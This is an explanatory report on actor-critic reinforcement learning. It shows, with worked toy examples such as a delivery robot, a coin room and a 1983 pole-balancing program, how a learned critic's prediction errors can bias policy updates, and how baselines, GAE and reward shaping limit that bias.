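# Learned critics as the immediate source of reinforcement in actor-critic learning

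## What a critic is and what it does to a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how things went. Actor-critic methods, a large family within it, train an actor, which chooses the actions, alongside a critic, which learns to predict how much reward will follow. These methods use the critic's predictions to adjust the actor, so whether an action becomes more or less likely depends on those predictions, which can be wrong.

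The idea goes back to the early 1980s. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester et al., 1999) gave the policy its own function approximator (nowadays a neural network), separate from the one that predicts reward, and adjusted the policy along the gradient of expected reward. Most of the systems relevant to this report follow that pattern.

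### Reward, return and value

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes learning as a loop. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The designer defines the task by choosing what earns reward. In the book's example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

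A small example illustrates the other definitions. A delivery robot has to get back to its charging dock. It stands at a junction with two doors, each leading to a hallway that ends at the dock but is sometimes blocked by boxes. The left hallway is clear 80% of the time and the right hallway 40%. The designer's program gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. In each run, the robot takes one step through a door and a second down the hallway to the dock or the boxes.

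The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards more. With γ = 0.9, a dock reward on the second step counts for 0.9 at the junction. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set γ = 1, so every run has a return of either 1 or 0.

The *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot starts out choosing each door half the time. The *true value* of a state, V^π(s), is the average return that the current policy would get from there. It is 0.8 in the left hallway, 0.4 in the right hallway and 0.6 at the junction. These values depend on the policy as well as on the building. If the robot chose the left door 90% of the time, the junction's true value would rise to 0.76 with no change to the building.

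The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average action in the same state. At the junction, going left has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and going right has an advantage of −0.2.

The *critic* estimates these values from experience. Its prediction for state s is written V_φ(s), where φ stands for the critic's adjustable numbers. Some critics predict the return from a state and an action together, written Q_φ(s,a). The *critic error* is the prediction minus the true value. For example, a critic that still predicted 0.6 for the junction after the robot had shifted to the left door would have an error of −0.16. Sutton and Barto point out that values are much harder to determine than rewards, because the environment supplies rewards directly, while the agent has to repeatedly estimate values from what it observes.

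There are two basic ways to train a critic, and Liu, in *Actor-Critic Methods*, a set of course notes, puts them side by side. The Monte Carlo way waits for the run to finish and moves the prediction toward the return that actually came. The other way, *bootstrapping*, waits only one step and moves the prediction toward the reward just received plus the critic's own prediction for the next state. The gap between that target and the old prediction is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

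δ = r + γV_φ(s′) − V_φ(s)

Sutton and Barto explain bootstrapping with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. After 25 minutes in a traffic jam, she expects another 25, so she can raise her original estimate toward 50 before she gets home. Temporal-difference (TD) methods update their estimates in this way. Sutton and Barto report that these methods have usually learned faster in practice than Monte Carlo methods on tasks with random outcomes, although nobody has proved that they must. The simplest TD method provably converges to the true values of a fixed policy if the critic keeps a separate entry for each state and the step sizes are suitable. Some of the proofs extend to linear approximations, but none cover large neural networks, which is one reason critic errors deserve attention.

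### The plain policy-gradient update

An agent can learn a policy without any critic. The classic method, REINFORCE, runs the policy to the end of an episode and then makes this change for each action along the way:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α for a small step size and G for the return that followed the action. The last factor is the direction in which changing θ raises the log-probability of that action fastest. The update is therefore proportional to the return, and it makes the action more likely if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative.

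Suppose the robot's policy stores one preference number per door, both zero at first, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. With α = 0.1, a single successful trip through the left door raises the probability of going left from 0.50 to about 0.525. A successful first trip through the right door would instead lower it to about 0.475. A trip that ends at the boxes has a return of 0 and changes nothing. The policy comes to favor the left door in the long run only because its successes come twice as often, and the robot may need many runs before that shows.

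This noise is the main complaint against the plain method, and it gets worse in longer tasks, where the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the others. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) list six quantities that can replace G: the total reward of the episode, the reward after the action, that reward minus a baseline, the action's true value, its advantage, and a TD error computed from true values. The advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any choice. Their intuitive explanation is that the advantage is positive exactly when the action was better than the policy's default behavior, so the update makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, instead of making every action that was followed by reward more likely. The true advantage is unknown, so an algorithm uses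 a critic to estimate it.

### Three ways to use a critic

The smallest change to the plain method is to use the critic as a baseline, subtracting its prediction from the return so that the update is scaled by G − V_φ(s). With an accurate critic, reaching the dock now counts as 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and hitting the boxes as −0.6, so the robot learns from failures too. Even a bad baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The baseline is the same for both doors, and the doors' probabilities always sum to one, so its effects on the update cancel on average. Every reward in the run still enters the update at full strength.

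Even a crude baseline can help a lot. Sutton and Barto used a single learned number as the baseline for a whole maze, which had three positions that looked identical to the program and reversed controls in the middle one. With this baseline, the policy could use a step size 16 times larger than the best one for plain REINFORCE, and it learned much faster.

When the critic stands in for future reward, the algorithm scales the update by the TD error instead of waiting for the return. When the robot goes through the left door, the reward for that step is 0, so with an accurate critic δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. This equals the advantage, and the algorithm has it before anyone knows whether there are boxes in the hallway. In general, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the TD error equals the advantage on average if the value function is exact, and otherwise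 includes the critic's approximation error. The current step's reward is the only real reward in the formula, and the critic supplies the other terms.

The table shows this for the robot's first choice of door. The push is the change to the left door's preference before multiplying by α, and its variance measures how much it differs from run to run.

| What scales the update at the junction | Average push toward the left door | Variance |
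|---|---|---|
| The return | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| The return minus a baseline of 0.6 | +0.10 | 0.05 |
| The TD error, accurate critic | +0.10 | 0 |
| The TD error, critic puts the right hallway at 0.9 | −0.025 | 0.016 |

The last row shows the drawback of using the critic as the source of reinforcement. If the critic overestimates the value of the right hallway, each trip through the right door produces a TD error of +0.3, and on average the policy drifts toward the worse door. The same mistake would not affect the door choice if the critic were only a baseline, because the baseline formula doesn't use the prediction for the next state. Even a baseline of 0.9 at the junction, where the true value is 0.6, would leave the average push at +0.10.

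Writers disagree about whether a value function used only as a baseline counts as a critic. Sutton and Barto say it doesn't, because the policy's learning depends on the quality of the predictions only when they are used for bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent tutorial, counts REINFORCE with a learned baseline as a simple actor-critic method. The wider usage is more practical, because the same network is often used for both the baseline and bootstrapping. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy, a setting called λ controls the balance between the two.

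The remaining arrangement drops the log-probability formula and adjusts the actor to raise the critic's prediction directly. For example, the robot might choose a speed instead of a door, and the critic Q_φ(s,a) would take that speed as an input. Because the critic is differentiable, the algorithm can work out whether a slightly higher speed would raise the predicted return. It then changes the actor's parameters so that the actor outputs speeds with higher predicted returns. Liu gives this as the idea behind the deterministic policy gradient, which DDPG and TD3 use. Soft actor-critic (SAC) does something similar with a policy that keeps some randomness, and adds a bonus for staying random.

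Under this arrangement, the actor's update contains no reward term, and reward affects the actor only through the critic's training targets. Liu concludes that if the critic overestimates actions close to the ones the actor currently chooses, the update moves the actor directly toward them.

### The immediate source of reinforcement and the distant one

Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal, which defines the problem, from the *reinforcement signal*, which is the number that directs the changes a learning algorithm makes to its policy or to anything else it learns. In plain REINFORCE, the reinforcement signal is the return, which consists only of rewards. In a one-step actor-critic method, it is the TD error.

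Two runs of the robot show how the critic's signal can differ from the reward. Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere and moves halfway toward its target at each update, and the algorithm also uses the one-step TD error to update the policy. On the first run, the robot goes left and reaches the dock. For the choice of door, δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the policy does not change. The reward arrives one step later, in the hallway, where δ = 1, and the critic raises its prediction for the left hallway to 0.5. On the second run, the robot goes left again and hits the boxes. The choice of door now has δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, so the probability of going left rises. The door choice was therefore strengthened only on the run that earned no reward. Plain REINFORCE would have used 1 for that choice on the first run and 0 on the second.

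The reverse also happens. Once the critic predicts a reward perfectly, its arrival produces a TD error of zero and reinforces nothing.

The critic's prediction is the immediate cause of what the policy learns, and reward is the more distant cause. The 0.5 that reinforced the second choice came from the dock reward of the first run. If the designer had never given any reward, this critic's output and every TD error would have stayed at zero. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary for this reason, and they compare the critic's output to conditioned reinforcement in psychology. People work for money, for example, because of what having it predicts.

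The same vocabulary applies to language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, when a checker or a learned reward model scores it. A critic in this setting predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. It is optional, and the survey finds that methods without a critic dominate current practice.

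For any trained agent, we therefore need to find out what number reinforced the policy, what the critic had learned to predict by that point, and whether the critic's errors changed what the policy learned. The third question is the hardest to answer because it requires comparing the critic's prediction with the true value. We can estimate the true value by running the policy many times from the same state and averaging the returns, which gives a Monte Carlo value. For example, if the robot goes down the right hallway a hundred times and reaches the dock about forty times, a critic that predicted ninety arrivals overestimated the value. Whether that error affected the robot's choice of door depends on which of the formulas above was used to compute the reinforcement.

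## How errors in the critic reach the policy

An error in the critic changes the average policy update only if the error varies with the action. If the critic is wrong by the same amount for every action in a state, the average update is still correct, even when the error is large. A smaller error that differs between actions can reverse the update, making the worse action more likely.

### Subtracting a function of the state

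Let b(s) be any function of the state alone. Subtracting it from the return changes the update for action a by −b(s) ∇ log π(a|s), leaving out the step size. The policy itself picks the action, so the average change in state s is

−b(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s)

Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, each term in the sum reduces to ∇π(a|s). These terms add up to the gradient of Σ_a π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The average change is therefore zero for every b(s).

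The proof holds even if b(s) is far from the true value. At the delivery robot's junction, a baseline of 1,000 would make the individual pushes enormous but leave their average at +0.10. Sutton and colleagues show that when a learned action-value function replaces the return, their gradient formulas still hold if any function of state is added, although this can change the variance a lot.

One limit of the proof is that the baseline b must not carry information about the chosen action or anything after it. Schulman and colleagues let b depend only on states and actions that came before the chosen action. A baseline that takes the action as an input breaks this rule, and a baseline fitted to the same runs used for the policy update can break it by accident. Schulman and colleagues therefore compute each policy update with the old critic and refit the critic afterward. If they refit the critic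 first, it could memorize the batch and make every TD error zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that batch.

The other limit is that the result covers only the average update at one fixed policy. Training consists of individual noisy steps that each change the policy, so a wrong baseline may still harm learning even though it leaves the average update unchanged. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. It finds that the variance is unbounded with or without a value baseline, and that the baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) also argues that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective don't fully explain how such learners behave.

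### What is left over in a one-step update

The TD error contains two predictions, one for the current state and one for the next. To see what their errors do, write each prediction as the true value plus the critic error, V_φ = V^π + ε, and take the average of δ for a given state and action:

E[δ|s,a] = E[r + γV^π(s′)|s,a] − V^π(s) + γE[ε(s′)|s,a] − ε(s)

The first part, E[r + γV^π(s′)|s,a], is the true value of taking action a in state s. Subtracting V^π(s) from it gives the advantage, so

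E[δ|s,a] = A^π(s,a) + γE[ε(s′)|s,a] − ε(s)

The term −ε(s) depends only on the state, so by the proof above it cancels on average. The term γE[ε(s′)|s,a] generally doesn't cancel, because different actions lead to different next states. Actions that tend to lead to overvalued states get too much reinforcement, and those that tend to lead to undervalued states get too little.

More data does not remove the bias from an inaccurate critic if the critic stays the same. Schulman and colleagues therefore consider this bias worse than noise. Noise only increases the number of samples the algorithm needs, but bias can prevent it from converging, or make it settle on a policy that isn't even locally optimal, however many samples it gets.

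A critic's error biases the policy update only if it differs between actions. If the critic overvalues every possible next state by the same amount, the error cancels like a baseline. So a critic's average prediction error is a poor guide to the harm it does. A critic that overvalues every state by 10 might cause no bias, while one that is off by 0.1 in a single state might reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions. Schulman and colleagues left open how value error relates to policy-gradient error, and therefore which error measure to use when training a critic.

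The policy is less protected from errors in a critic of the form Q_φ(s,a). If the algorithm scales the update by Q_φ(s,a) directly, the critic's error for that action enters the update, and only the part of the error that is the same for all actions cancels.

### A coin room and a bare wall

Suppose an agent in a start state can go left, into a room with a coin, or right, to a bare wall. Entering either place gives no reward. The next step gives a reward of 1 in the coin room and 0 at the wall, and then the episode ends. The policy picks each direction half the time, and γ = 1.

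| State | True value | Critic's prediction | Critic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Coin room | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |

The true advantage of going left is +0.5, and that of going right is −0.5. The one-step TD errors are

left: δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.55 = −0.35

right: δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.55 = +0.35

The bias formula gives the same numbers. For going left, it gives 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.05 = −0.35. The average update therefore makes the agent more likely to walk to the wall, even though it has never received a reward there.

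Going left is actually better by 1, but the critic's errors at the two destinations differ by 0.9 − (−0.8) = 1.7 in the wall's favor, enough to reverse the comparison. The error at the start state does not affect this comparison. If the critic predicted 5 for the start, both signals would drop by 4.45 and the average update would not change.

### Looking further ahead with λ

Waiting for more real rewards before using the critic can reduce the effect of its errors. A K-step estimate of the advantage adds up K steps of reward and then uses the critic's prediction for the state reached. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) derives the estimate's average error as γ^K ε(s_{t+K}) − ε(s_t), where ε(s) is the critic's error at state s. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, discounting shrinks the later error to about 37% of its size. With γ = 1, the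 error at the later state counts in full, however long the wait, unless the episode ends first.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analyzed and named, avoids committing to one K. It averages the estimates for all K, giving the K-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(K−1). This average simplifies to a discounted sum of TD errors:

Â_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}

At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return minus V_φ(s_t).

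The critic's errors mostly cancel in the same way. Consider the state that the agent reaches l + 1 steps after time t. Its error enters one TD error as the next state, with weight γ(γλ)^l, and the following TD error as the current state, with weight −(γλ)^(l+1). Adding the two weights leaves γ(1 − λ)(γλ)^l. Over the whole run, the critic's errors therefore contribute

γ(1 − λ) Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l ε(s_{t+l+1}) − ε(s_t)

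Setting λ = 0 recovers the one-step result, while λ = 1 removes the whole sum and leaves only −ε(s_t), which cancels on average. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtain the same factor for runs of limited length.

In the coin-and-wall example, each action has only one later TD error, which is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 in the coin room and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 at the wall. The signal is therefore −0.35 + 0.8λ for going left and 0.35 − 0.9λ for going right.

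| λ | Signal for left | Signal for right | Average push toward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | +0.35 | −0.175 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.038 |
| 0.95 | +0.41 | −0.505 | +0.229 |
| 1 | +0.45 | −0.55 | +0.250 |

The push is again the change to the left action's preference before it is multiplied by the step size. It changes sign at λ ≈ 0.41, so any lower λ pushes the policy toward the wall. At λ = 0.95 the push is about 8% weaker than it should be, which is a small error given how bad the critic is. At λ = 1 it is exactly right, although the individual signals are still off by 0.05.

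In a long episode, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) with λ = 0.95 spreads the weight on the critic's errors over many states, mainly the next twenty or so, but barely reduces the total. With γ = 1 and a hundred later states, the weights add up to 1 − 0.95^100, or about 0.99. Spreading the weight helps if the errors vary from state to state and average out, or if the later states hardly depend on the action in question. It helps much less if one action leads into a whole region that the critic overvalues.

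The cancellation at λ = 1 also depends on how the run ends. If the episode has ended, the remaining value is zero and the algorithm can use that. But if the program cuts the run off after n steps and uses the critic's value for the rest, an error of γ^n ε(s_{t+n}) stays in the estimate even at λ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested different values of λ on simulated robots. Values between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for pole balancing, averaged over 21 random seeds, and values between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best for a two-legged walker. A four-legged robot learned best with λ = 0.96, ahead of both λ = 0 and training without a learned value function, while a biped learning to stand up did about equally well at 0.96 and 1. The researchers report that one-step estimates gave excessive bias and poor performance. These results fit the formula, but they don't isolate the effect of the bias, because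 changing λ also changes the noise.

In PPO, baseline errors can affect which samples count toward the update, even at λ = 1. The clipping rule drops some samples based partly on whether the estimated advantage is positive or negative, and a baseline error can flip that sign. The baseline proof doesn't cover this effect. Su and colleagues measured the interaction between baseline error and clipping on a small eight-step task. With 64 updates per batch, it was nearly five times larger with a slowly learning critic than with a fast one. With only 16, clipping never occurred. They present this as a check that the mechanism exists, and the toy task gives little idea of its size in large models.

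### Which errors get corrected

So far the critic has stayed fixed. In practice it keeps learning, and an error matters less if it is soon corrected. Suppose each visit to the coin room or the wall in the example moves the prediction there a tenth of the way toward the reward received. After five visits to each, the prediction is still slightly higher for the wall (0.531) than for the coin room (0.528). After six, it is higher for the coin room (0.575 against 0.478), and one-step updates, which until then pushed the policy the wrong way on average, start to favor going left.

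That calculation assumes equal visits, but a policy learning from one-step signals goes right more and more often at first. This helps correct the overvalued wall, because the agent keeps going there and getting nothing, which lowers the prediction. Even if the agent never entered the coin room, fifteen visits to the wall would lower the wall's prediction to 0.185, below the coin room's 0.2. Going left would then look better, and the agent would find out what the coin is worth.

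*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls it corrective feedback when a learner tries actions it overrates and so collects the data that corrects the mistake.

Undervaluation is not corrected this way. Suppose the wall gives a reward of 0.3 instead of nothing. Repeated visits now lower its predicted value to 0.3, which is accurate. The critic still predicts 0.2 for the coin room, so one-step updates keep favoring the wall, and the policy makes fewer of the trips to the coin room that would improve the critic. A softmax policy never stops going left entirely, so the error might still disappear eventually, but the correction can become very slow. With λ = 1 the problem is much smaller, because a single trip to the coin gives a return of 1 against a baseline of about 0.3, so going left gets a large positive signal whatever the critic predicts for the coin room.

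Even overvalued states don't always get corrected. In the example, the episode ends right after the coin room or the wall, so the critic trains on real rewards. When the critic bootstraps, it trains on its own prediction for the next state. If that prediction is wrong, visiting the current state more often repeats the mistake. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree of states where only the ends of the branches give reward. The agent visits each end less often than the states above it, so the predictions that cause the errors improve slowest.

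Kumar and colleagues also ran a test in which the learner could train on every possible transition, which rules out poor exploration as the cause. When the learner trained on true values, errors tended to shrink where the policy visited more. When it trained on bootstrapped targets, there were long periods in which errors grew where the policy visited more. These tests used Q-learning, which picks actions directly from a learned Q_φ(s,a), so the size of the effect may differ in methods with a separate actor. Kumar and colleagues argue that actor-critic methods that bootstrap have the same weakness.

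### Critics that match the policy

One kind of critic can replace the return without its errors biasing the average update. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that the policy gradient stays exact when a learned function f_w(s,a), with adjustable parameters w, replaces the true action value, provided that f_w meets two conditions.

The condition on its form, which they call compatibility, is that

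∇_w f_w(s,a) = ∇_θ log π(a|s)

In practice, the critic is therefore a weighted sum of the same quantities that set the direction of the policy update, with one weight per policy parameter. Sutton and colleagues report Tsitsiklis's remark that such a linear critic may be the only kind that meets the requirement on the critic's form. The critic must also be trained until its weights w converge to a local optimum of the squared error against unbiased estimates of the true action values, with states and actions weighted by how often the current policy produces them.

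At that optimum, the critic's remaining error has an average product of zero with ∇_w f_w, which equals ∇ log π by compatibility. The error's average product with ∇ log π is what it would add to the policy update, so the error adds nothing.

A compatible critic can be wrong about every action's advantage and still give the correct policy gradient. Suppose a robot passes two junctions equally often, and its policy has a single parameter that sets the preference for left over right at both. It currently chooses each direction half the time. Left is better than right by 1 at one junction and by 0.2 at the other, so the true advantages are ±0.5 and ±0.1. A compatible critic also has a single parameter, and its best fit is ±0.3 at both junctions. These estimates are all wrong, but the policy can only shift both junctions together, so its gradient depends on the average gap between left and right,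 which the critic correctly estimates as 0.6.

A compatible critic averages to zero over the policy's actions in each state, so it estimates advantages. Sutton and colleagues stress that it has to get the relative values of the actions right within each state, but not their absolute values or how those vary between states.

Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached a closely related result in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They showed that the actor's gradient depends on the action values only through their projection onto a small set of features fixed by the actor's parameters. The critic only has to learn that projection, which is far simpler than the full value function. It must include the required features but may add others, which can help when some of the required ones are close to zero or nearly duplicate each other. Their later paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, extended the analysis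 to a broad class of state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

Konda and Tsitsiklis's guarantee also requires the actor to learn more slowly than the critic, with the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's shrinking to zero. The policy is then nearly fixed relative to the critic, so the critic can keep up with it. If the critic learns from full returns, the policy gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero, which usually means that the policy approaches a local optimum. If the critic bootstraps, the gradient only becomes small, and how small depends on how close the critic's version of λ is to 1. They still expected the bootstrapping critic to do better in practice because it is less noisy.

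Su and colleagues give a version of the timing condition for PPO. In their bound, the feedback between actor and critic errors grows with the square of the actor's step size divided by the critic's, and it disappears at λ = 1 if the final values are correct. They make strong assumptions, including that the critic can represent the true values exactly, and they say the result does not cover unrestricted neural networks.

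Ordinary critics don't meet the compatibility conditions. The coin-and-wall critic predicts value from the state alone, so it has the wrong form, and it hasn't finished training. For a large neural network, a compatible critic would need as many weights as the policy has parameters, and its features would change after every policy update. Schulman and colleagues add that the theory doesn't show how to use the order of events in time to estimate advantages better, which is the problem GAE addresses. Compatibility shows that a critic's errors can be harmless, but it gives little reason to expect this of the critics people actually train.

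### TD errors as shaped rewards

Another guarantee comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. In slides on the main paper on the subject, Klassen (2016) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded the agent for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

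Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. Choose a function Φ(s), called a potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away again, so going in circles gains nothing. Every optimal policy for the shaped task is also optimal for the original one, and the reverse holds too.

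The reason is the same cancellation that appeared in GAE. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. As Klassen notes, every action value and state value therefore drops by Φ(s) under any policy, so the advantages don't change. Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other safe transformation is multiplying the rewards by a positive number.

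The guarantee has conditions:

- The learner has to maximize the full sum of shaped rewards, with the same γ that appears in F.
- The potential must depend on the state and not on the action. The course notes *Reward Shaping* also allow it to vary with the time step, as long as the potential added on arriving in a state is the one subtracted on leaving it.
- If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state from which no more reward can come, and the potential there must be zero.

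A bad potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner's updates as starting its action values at the potential. A misleading potential therefore has the same effect as misleading initial values, which the learner may need a lot of experience to overcome.

The TD error is the reward plus γV_φ(s′) − V_φ(s), which is a shaped reward with the critic as the potential. Schulman and colleagues use this to interpret GAE as a sum of shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ. At λ = 1, this discount equals the γ in the shaping term, so the critic's predictions cancel and even a very inaccurate critic does not change the advantages on average.

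In the coin-and-wall example, going right earns a shaped reward of +0.35 on the first step and −0.9 on the second. The total is −0.55, which equals the return of 0 minus the baseline of 0.55. Going left earns −0.35 and then +0.8, for a total of +0.45. A learner that adds the rewards from both steps therefore learns to go left.

A learner that uses only the first TD error credits the choice to go right with the 0.9 that the critic predicts for the wall, but leaves out the step on which that 0.9 is subtracted. The −0.9 is the TD error at the wall, so it applies to whatever the agent does there, after the decision to go right has already received its +0.35. In effect, this learner discounts all later shaped rewards to zero, while F still uses γ = 1. This violates the condition that the discounts match, so the guarantee no longer applies. Settings of λ between 0 and 1 violate it to a lesser degree,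 since they count the later corrections at reduced weight.

Schulman and colleagues show that if the critic Φ, used as the shaping potential, equals the true value function, the choice of action affects the average shaped reward only on the next step. The later TD errors then average zero whichever action the agent took, so dropping them removes noise without adding bias. One-step learning therefore avoids bias to the extent that the critic is accurate, at least about the differences in value between the states that the actions lead to.

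## The 1983 pole balancer and its internal reinforcement

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) described one of the first actor-critic programs in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. The program learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Its only outside signal was a penalty when it failed, so on all other steps it learned from changes in its critic's predictions of failure.

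### The cart, the pole and the boxes

A hinge joins the bottom of the pole to a cart on a short, straight track. Every fiftieth of a second of simulated time, the program must push the cart left or right with a force of fixed size. A trial ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart goes more than 2.4 meters from the center of the track. The program then receives a signal of −1 and a new trial begins. The signal is 0 on all other steps.

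Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and its rate of change. Barto and colleagues divided position into three intervals, cart speed into three, angle into six and the angle's rate of change into three, giving 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 boxes. The only information the program receives about the state is which box it is in. The program starts without any equations of motion, so it must learn by trial which way to push in each box.

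The boxes came from BOXES, a program that Michie and Chambers published in 1968, which used 225 of them. For each box, the program separately recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right. UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* recommends this kind of trial-and-error controller for processes that are too complicated to model accurately.

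The penalty comes late, which makes it hard to tell which push caused the failure. By the time the pole passes 12 degrees, that push may be dozens of steps in the past, and the last few pushes may have been sensible attempts to keep the pole up.

### The two update rules

The program has an actor, the associative search element (ASE), which chooses the pushes, and a critic, the adaptive critic element (ACE), which predicts failure. National Taiwan University's *Neural Networks Homework #3* lists the equations for both. This section gives them in full but uses different letters for the two decay rates.

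Let x_i(t) be 1 if the cart and pole are in box i at time t, and 0 otherwise. The actor stores one weight w_i per box and computes

y(t) = f[Σ_i w_i x_i(t) + noise]

where f gives +1 (push right) if the quantity in brackets is zero or more and −1 (push left) if it is negative. Only the current box has x_i = 1, so the sum is just that box's weight. The noise makes the program try both pushes while the weight is near zero.

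The critic also stores one number per box, v_i. Its prediction is the number for the current box:

p(t) = Σ_i v_i x_i(t)

From this the program computes what Barto and colleagues call the internal reinforcement:

r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1)

This is the TD error, written for the step that has just ended. When the pole falls, no box is active, so p(t) = 0.

The internal reinforcement adjusts both parts:

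w_i ← w_i + α r̂(t) e_i(t)

v_i ← v_i + β r̂(t) x̄_i(t)

Here α and β are step sizes, and e_i and x̄_i are *eligibility traces*, fading records of which boxes the program has recently passed through. They change at each step as follows:

e_i(t+1) = d e_i(t) + (1 − d) y(t) x_i(t)

x̄_i(t+1) = c x̄_i(t) + (1 − c) x_i(t)

The actor's trace also records the direction of the push. If the program pushed right in some box and r̂ is then negative, the weight for that box falls and a push to the left becomes more likely there. A positive r̂ makes the program more likely to repeat the push it made in that box.

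The trace fades by a factor of d per step, so each push is reinforced by the r̂ that follows it, plus d times the next one, plus d² times the one after that, and so on. Generalized advantage estimation uses the same sum, with γλ in place of d. With d = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, the actor learns as if λ were about 0.95, so it does not depend entirely on the critic's next prediction.

### How one failure spreads to earlier boxes

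Suppose the pole passes through four boxes, A, B, C and D, as it falls, spending one step in each, and the program makes the same pushes on four trials in a row. All predictions start at zero. To keep the arithmetic short, let c and d be zero, so each update affects only the box just left, and let γ = 0.95 and β = 0.5.

| | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External signal, every trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
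| Internal reinforcement, trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Internal reinforcement, trial 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.475 | −0.5 |
| Internal reinforcement, trial 3 | 0 | −0.226 | −0.475 | −0.25 |
| Internal reinforcement, trial 4 | −0.107 | −0.338 | −0.356 | −0.125 |

On the first trial, r̂ is 0 until the pole falls. The penalty then lowers the prediction for D to −0.5. On the second trial, the prediction drops from 0 to −0.5 when the program moves from C to D, so r̂ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.475. This negative r̂ punishes the push in C, although the external signal on that step is 0, and also lowers the prediction for C. By the fourth trial, the prediction for A has fallen too.

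Meanwhile, the penalty for the fall shrinks as the critic learns to predict it. On the third trial, the program already receives a larger penalty for entering D than for letting the pole drop.

After four trials the predictions are about −0.05 for A, −0.28 for B, −0.65 for C and −0.94 for D. Suppose a different push in D on the fifth trial tips the pole back into B. The internal reinforcement is 0.95 × (−0.28) + 0.94, or about +0.67. The external signal in this task is never positive, so the positive reinforcement for this recovery comes entirely from the critic.

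Even if the pole stays in D for another step, r̂ = 0.95 × (−0.94) + 0.94, or about +0.05. The program gets a little credit for delaying the failure, and the prediction for D moves slightly back toward zero.

Between failures, r(t) is 0, so the internal reinforcement is γp(t) − p(t−1). On those steps, every adjustment to the actor and the critic comes from a difference between two predictions.

Traces speed up the spreading. With c = 0.8, the first failure alone would lower the predictions for all four boxes, by 0.10 for D, 0.08 for C, 0.064 for B and 0.051 for A. The prediction for A would then begin to reflect the risk of failure on the second trial instead of the fifth.

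### Learning with and without the critic

Without the critic, r(t) replaces r̂(t) in the actor's rule, and the weights change only when a trial ends. With d = 0.9, a push ten steps before the last one gets 35% as much blame as the last push, and a push fifty steps before it gets 0.5%. The blame falls on all recent pushes, including correct ones that came too late. The actor can still learn, since bad pushes come shortly before failures more often than good ones do, but it needs many failures to distinguish them.

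An actor on its own also learns less often as it gets better. In its demonstration of BOXES, UNSW defines success as balancing the pole for 10,000 steps, during which an actor on its own would receive at most one signal. With a critic, the actor receives a signal whenever the pole moves into a more dangerous box and another when the pole leaves it.

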